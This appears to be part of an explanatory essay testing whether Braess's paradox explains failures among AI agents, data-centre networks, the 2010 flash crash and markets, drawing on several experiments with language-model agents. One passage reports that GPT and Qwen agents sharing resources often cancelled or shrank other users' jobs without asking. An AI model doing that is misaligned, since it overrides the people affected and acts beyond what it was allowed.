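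Johnson studied agents that decide whether to use a single resource. Seven agents running small language models competed for a resource with room for between one and six of them. When it had room for fewer than about half, the simplest population, whose agents requested access at random, overloaded it least often. When it had room for more, populations that mixed different models and learned from experience did best and almost never overloaded it. The random agents had an advantage, because their chance of requesting access was set to the ratio of capacity to agents, which requires a designer who knows both numbers.

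In a similar game with three or four agents, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar …* reports overloads in 72.5% of rounds for larger commercial models and 53.8% for smaller ones, compared with 26% to 31% for coin flips. Other settings varied between those runs, so model size may not explain the whole gap. Neither experiment is evidence of Braess's paradox, because the agents did badly when capacity was scarce, and added capacity did not cause the poor results.

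### When the addition is information

An agent can use only the services it knows about, so a longer list of tools can have the same effect as a new connector. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) studied networks whose users each know about only some of the links. In their version of the paradox, a group of users learns about more links and its own delay increases.

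They proved that this is impossible exactly when the network consists of sections joined end to end, and every route through a section has at least one link that no other route through that section uses. This condition is stricter than being series-parallel, so the informational paradox can occur in some networks that are immune to the ordinary one. Parallel servers meet the condition because each server is a separate route, so at equilibrium agents can't lose by learning about another server.

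Agents that haven't reached an equilibrium don't have this protection. Ezaki and colleagues cut server A's capacity from six jobs to three. After the cut, showing GPT-6 Luna agents the record of A's success lowered the average number of completed jobs from 4.71 to 3.75, because too many agents chose A.

The theorem also protects only the group that receives the information. Suppose the formats in the two-step task were compatible all along, and half the agents know only about the shared search and the other half only about the shared summariser. Every task takes 15 seconds, and the network passes Acemoglu and colleagues' test.

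Now the first half learn about the shared summariser. They switch to it until it takes 10 seconds, the same as their private one. Their own tasks still take 15 seconds, but everyone else's now take 20. Then the second half learn about the shared search and switch to it until it takes 10 seconds too. Their tasks still take 20 seconds, but the first half's rise from 15 to 20. Together, the two updates slowed everyone's tasks from 15 seconds to 20, but neither slowed the agents that received it, so two developers who each tested an update only on their own agents would have found no slowdown.

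### The ZCube data-centre network

In *Fewer Paths, Better Performance*, Chen (2026) uses Braess's paradox to explain an improvement in a real AI data centre. The cluster has about a thousand GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and serves the language model GLM-5.1 to programmers. Its old network had a top layer of "spine" switches that provided many paths between the "leaf" switches the GPUs plug into. The replacement, called ZCube, has no spine and uses one route for each pair of GPUs. Throughput rose by 15%, and the cost of switches and optical parts fell by a third. Chen works at HARNETS.AI and calls the cluster "our production deployment", so this wasn't an independent test.

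The result isn't Braess's paradox, because no agent chose a route in the old network. A fixed formula assigned each flow of data to a path without regard to congestion, so there was no equilibrium for an extra path to make worse. Chen accepts that this isn't the paradox in the strict sense and calls it "Braess's shadow".

The old network also had the wrong shape for Braess's paradox. The paths between two leaf switches run side by side, each going up to a spine switch and down to the other leaf, with no cross link between the spines. Chen writes that this layout reproduces the classic four-node pattern, but that pattern includes a cross link. A detour through a third leaf switch could act as one, but the old network spread its traffic only over the shortest paths, which don't include such detours.

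Chen's paper gives a better explanation. The GPUs that process users' prompts sit in neighbouring blocks and send large amounts of data to the GPUs that generate the answers. In the old network, each block's traffic left through a few leaf switches, which became overloaded while others sat idle. ZCube's wiring spreads neighbouring GPUs across many switches. In a simulation where a quarter of the GPUs processed prompts, the busiest link carried 4.5 times the average load in the old design and 1.33 times in ZCube. The old network's traffic was again concentrated, but because of its wiring rather than anyone's choices.

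Chen also points out that immunity to the paradox can't explain the gain by itself, because any network with a single route per pair is immune, including very slow ones. Since the wiring and the number of paths changed together, the comparison can't show that having fewer paths helped. A fairer test would remove some spine switches from the old network and leave the rest unchanged.

### Overload from retries

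Shared services can also collapse because agents keep repeating failed requests. Suppose a server can complete 100 requests a second and normally receives 90. Rejecting a request takes a tenth of the work of completing one. A brief fault leaves 900 requests waiting, and agents retry each of them every second, so the server now receives 990 requests a second. Rejections take up nearly all its capacity, and it completes only about one request a second while 90 new ones arrive. The backlog keeps growing after the fault is gone. The server would have recovered by itself if fewer than 100 requests had been waiting.

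This is a feedback failure, because failed requests create the load that makes later requests fail. As in Braess's paradox, it may well be in each agent's interest to keep trying, but nobody has added a route and the system hasn't reached an equilibrium. Extra capacity would also help here instead of making things worse. With twice the capacity, the server in this example would complete about 112 requests a second and the backlog would shrink.

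Agents that react to the same information can crowd the same server when they retry. In a version of their server experiment without an outage, Ezaki and colleagues showed 16 GPT-6 Luna agents how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. All 16 first went to server A, which had room for six. The ten it rejected then all went to server B, which had room for two, and the remaining eight went back to A. When the agents couldn't see these counts, most of the ones A rejected tried A again, and the group finished its jobs sooner.

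## What happens in markets and among agents acting for different users

The flash crash of 6 May 2010, probably the best-known failure of interacting algorithms, was a feedback loop like the retry overload, not a case of Braess's paradox. But opening a new market can leave everyone worse off, which is very close to the paradox.

### The flash crash

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September.

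At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, on a day when prices were already volatile and buyers scarce, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The regulators didn't name the company, but according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), many press reports identified it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. The company set its program to target sales equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

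Fast traders were among the first buyers, but they never hold much for long. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues sorted the market's 15,000 accounts by how they traded. The 16 they classed as high-frequency traders had handled 34% of the volume on the three previous days, yet together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. The slower market makers never held more than 1,500. While the price was falling, long-term investors together sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought. Arbitrageurs bought much of this excess and sold shares, which spread the fall from futures to the stock market.

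The fast traders soon began reselling, largely to each other. According to the regulators, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the volume without bringing in new buyers, and the fund company's program sold more as volume rose. Its target was about 90 contracts for every 1,000 traded in the previous minute.

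By 2:45:28, the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. The remaining orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter or cancel orders, but no order could go through until an auction set a new opening price. More than half of the fund company's order was still unsold when trading stopped, but buyers came back and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Some individual shares fell further before they recovered. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below the 2:40 level.

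People still disagree about how much the algorithms contributed to the crash. In *Crash Cart* (2010), the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit". In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that fast traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last orders at each price just ahead of slower traders. The more cautious 2017 version reports that the relationship between fast traders' holdings and prices stayed much the same during the fall as on earlier days, while that of the market makers changed. Fast traders could still have made the fall worse, because trading that is harmless on a calm day can deepen a fall when most investors are selling.

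The seller's role is also disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller never accepted the prices on offer but waited for buyers to accept its own. Menkveld and Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that half of the seller's orders were market orders, which accept the best price available.

None of these accounts describes Braess's paradox. No one had just opened a route or added capacity, the traders hadn't settled into an equilibrium, and the demand to sell had just jumped. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the crash as a feedback loop, which falls under destabilising dynamics, one of its seven risk factors. The paper also lists three ways in which groups of agents fail: miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion between agents that are supposed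 to compete. Braess's paradox fits best under conflict, since each user cares only about its own delay. The paradox is also stable, which in one respect makes it worse than a flash crash. The E-mini recovered within half an hour, while a harmful link keeps slowing everyone down until someone closes it or conditions change.

### When a new market hurts everyone

Oliver Hart showed in 1975 that opening a new market can make everyone worse off if markets are incomplete, which means people can't insure against every risk they face. The harm comes through prices. The invented example below is similar to one David Newbery and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1984.

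Two regions grow the same crop and don't trade with each other. Every year one of them harvests 150 tonnes and the other 50, and each is equally likely to have the good year. The price per tonne in each region is 200 minus the number of tonnes sold there. The price is therefore 50 in a good year and 150 in a bad one, and the farmers earn 7,500 either way. They have no insurance and don't need it, because the price rises whenever their harvest is poor.

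A market then opens between the regions. Merchants ship the crop to wherever it costs more until each region consumes 100 tonnes at a price of 100. Farmers now earn 15,000 in a good year and 5,000 in a bad one. Their average income rises to 10,000, but if 5,000 is too little to keep a farm going, they would rather have the certain 7,500.

Consumers lose too. Before the market opened, the crop was worth an average of 6,250 a year more to them than they paid for it, and now that difference is always 5,000. They used to buy a lot in the cheap years, which more than made up for the expensive ones.

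| | Separate regions | Regions that trade |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers, good year | 7,500 | 15,000 |
| Farmers, bad year | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| Consumers, average | 6,250 | 5,000 |

This passes the strict test, with prices in place of delays. Someone added an option, everybody traded at the best price they could get, the same people ended up worse off, and closing the border would restore the old incomes. No single merchant does noticeable harm, just as no single driver does on Braess's network. The damage comes from ordinary price changes, not congestion, whereas the LessWrong post on markets looked for the paradox where people impose costs on others without paying for them. Price changes usually only move money between buyers and sellers, but here they also move income out of the years when farmers need it most.

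This result depends on the farmers having no insurance. If farmers in the two regions pooled their incomes, each group would earn 10,000 for certain and would be better off with the new market, though consumers would still lose. When people can trade every risk, a competitive equilibrium is efficient, so no arrangement that is still possible can be better for everyone.

Hart's result shows only that this can happen, not that it happens often. No experiment seems to have tested it with AI agents. Agents that spot price differences faster than human merchants wouldn't avoid the problem, because they would bring the two prices together sooner.

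### The race for faster trading links

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim showed in 2015 how faster connections between exchanges can start a costly race. Their examples include a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. When the price in one city moves, a firm with the faster link can trade against other firms' outdated offers in the other city before those firms withdraw them.

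The E-mini data fit this account. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in the three days before the flash crash, fast traders made 34% of the purchases that accepted a seller's posted price. They made 58% of the last such purchases before a price rise and 15% of those just after it.

Suppose two equally fast firms share $10 million a year from trades like these, and a faster link goes on sale for $4 million a year. If only one firm buys it, that firm wins every race and makes $6 million instead of $5 million. The other firm then makes nothing, so it buys the link too. The two are equally fast again and make $1 million each.

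This looks a lot like Braess's paradox, because buying the link is each firm's best choice and both would be better off if nobody had built it. But the link doesn't slow down when both firms use it. They lose money because they pay for an advantage that cancels out, and some of that money is income for the link's owner. Adding capacity elsewhere, which can fix Braess's paradox, wouldn't help here. Budish and colleagues instead proposed a trading rule under which an exchange collects orders and matches them all at once, for example every tenth of a second. A lead of a few milliseconds would then rarely matter, and the link could stay open.

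### When agents know each other's values

Extra information can also make a market of AI agents less efficient. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues had ten language models play three kinds of economic game and varied how much each agent knew about the others. In most runs, all the agents in a game were copies of one model, each told to maximise its own gain.

In the auction game, three buyers and three sellers each wanted to trade one item. Every buyer submitted one bid and every seller one asking price, all at the same time. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Under partial disclosure, agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, while under full disclosure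 they knew the exact values and costs.

In a second game, two agents with stocks of two resources bargained over an exchange. Under partial disclosure, each agent knew how the other ranked the resources. Under full disclosure, each knew the exact values the other placed on them.

| Share of the possible gains achieved | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Auction: GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
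| Auction: Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction: Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction: Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Exchange: GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Exchange: GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Exchange: GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Exchange: Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |

Auction results fell because both buyers and sellers became greedier. With exact figures, sellers on every model asked for more above their costs, and buyers on nine of the ten models bid further below their values. For Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the rules still paired buyers and sellers who could have achieved over 99% of the possible gains, but many bids were now below the asking price. Full disclosure also lowered results when Erdogan and colleagues paired different models, by 5 to 15 percentage points across all six combinations of four models.

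In the exchange game, disclosing exact values helped some models find better deals and helped others take a larger share of a smaller total. In markets that gave the second agent more room to take a larger share, GPT-6 Sol's second agent gained 11 points from full disclosure while its partner lost 22.5. With ten resources instead of two, good deals were harder to find, and full disclosure improved the results of nine of the ten models.

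A lone decision maker that chooses well can't lose from extra information or an added link, because it can always ignore them. In a group, an agent can't make the others ignore them too. The auction result has this much in common with Braess's paradox, and the comparison is fair because the markets, models and rules stayed the same.

But the agents probably weren't at an equilibrium. Suppose an item is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 40, and the buyer bids 60 while the seller asks for 80. They don't trade, so they lose a gain of 60. Either of them could have made 20 by accepting the other's price, so at least one misjudged the other. If the bid were below 40 and the asking price above 100, neither could have traded profitably by changing only their own price, but the average results don't show how often that happened. The agents also played each auction only once, so they had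 no chance to learn. Disclosure gave them no new option either, since they could have submitted the same prices without it. A closer test would repeat the auction until prices settled and check whether full disclosure still lowered the gains.

### One agent for each user

Agents that share resources on behalf of different users often do worse than a single agent that serves everyone. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings:

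- Researchers share a budget of AI tokens that is too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers share machines that test code before a release deadline.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- Groups of friends or travellers place a joint order or booking.

The table gives results for two models in the first three settings. The budget and code figures are percentages of the best possible result. The clinic figures are percentages of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who made way.

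| | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent met such requests about twice as often as the separate agents did.

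These results measure how much worse outcomes are when control is divided among agents, whereas the harm in Braess's paradox comes from adding a resource or connection. Both arrangements had the same resources, so the gap between them can't show whether any resource or connection was harmful. The arrangements also differed in what the agents knew, because the single agent received every user's requests directly.

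Much of the gap came from inaction and mistakes rather than from agents pursuing their own users' interests too well. With the token budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the joint orders, an agent often checked out before reading the message with the special request. At the clinic, many Sonnet 5 agents offered urgent patients a waiting list or self-care advice instead of an appointment.

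Failures like these can be fairly easy to fix. Stricter booking instructions raised the separate agents' clinic results to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, better than the single agent did without those instructions. In the bridge game, by contrast, thinking more clearly about one's own interest leads to the bad outcome.

Some of the selfish-looking behaviour even helped the group. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, and the runs where this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, though the users whose jobs were cut presumably didn't benefit.

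Paliskara and colleagues also ran separate agents with and without a way to message each other, which comes closer to a Braess test. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81.0% of cases without messages and 69.5% with them. Messages also hurt Qwen3.8-max but slightly helped GPT-5.6-terra. With the token budget, messages raised Opus 5's score from 7% to 30%.

An added connection did make things worse for some agents, but this doesn't establish the paradox, because nobody checked whether each agent was making its best choice given what the others did. An agent distracted by messages or waiting for replies could do better by ignoring them, whereas a driver on Braess's network gains nothing by ignoring the added link.

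A proper test would keep the users and their requests fixed, add one resource or connection, and compare each user's results before and after, once the agents' choices had settled. The addition could be a connector between two busy services, like the one in the two-step task. A second testing machine would not be suitable, because it would just be another parallel server.
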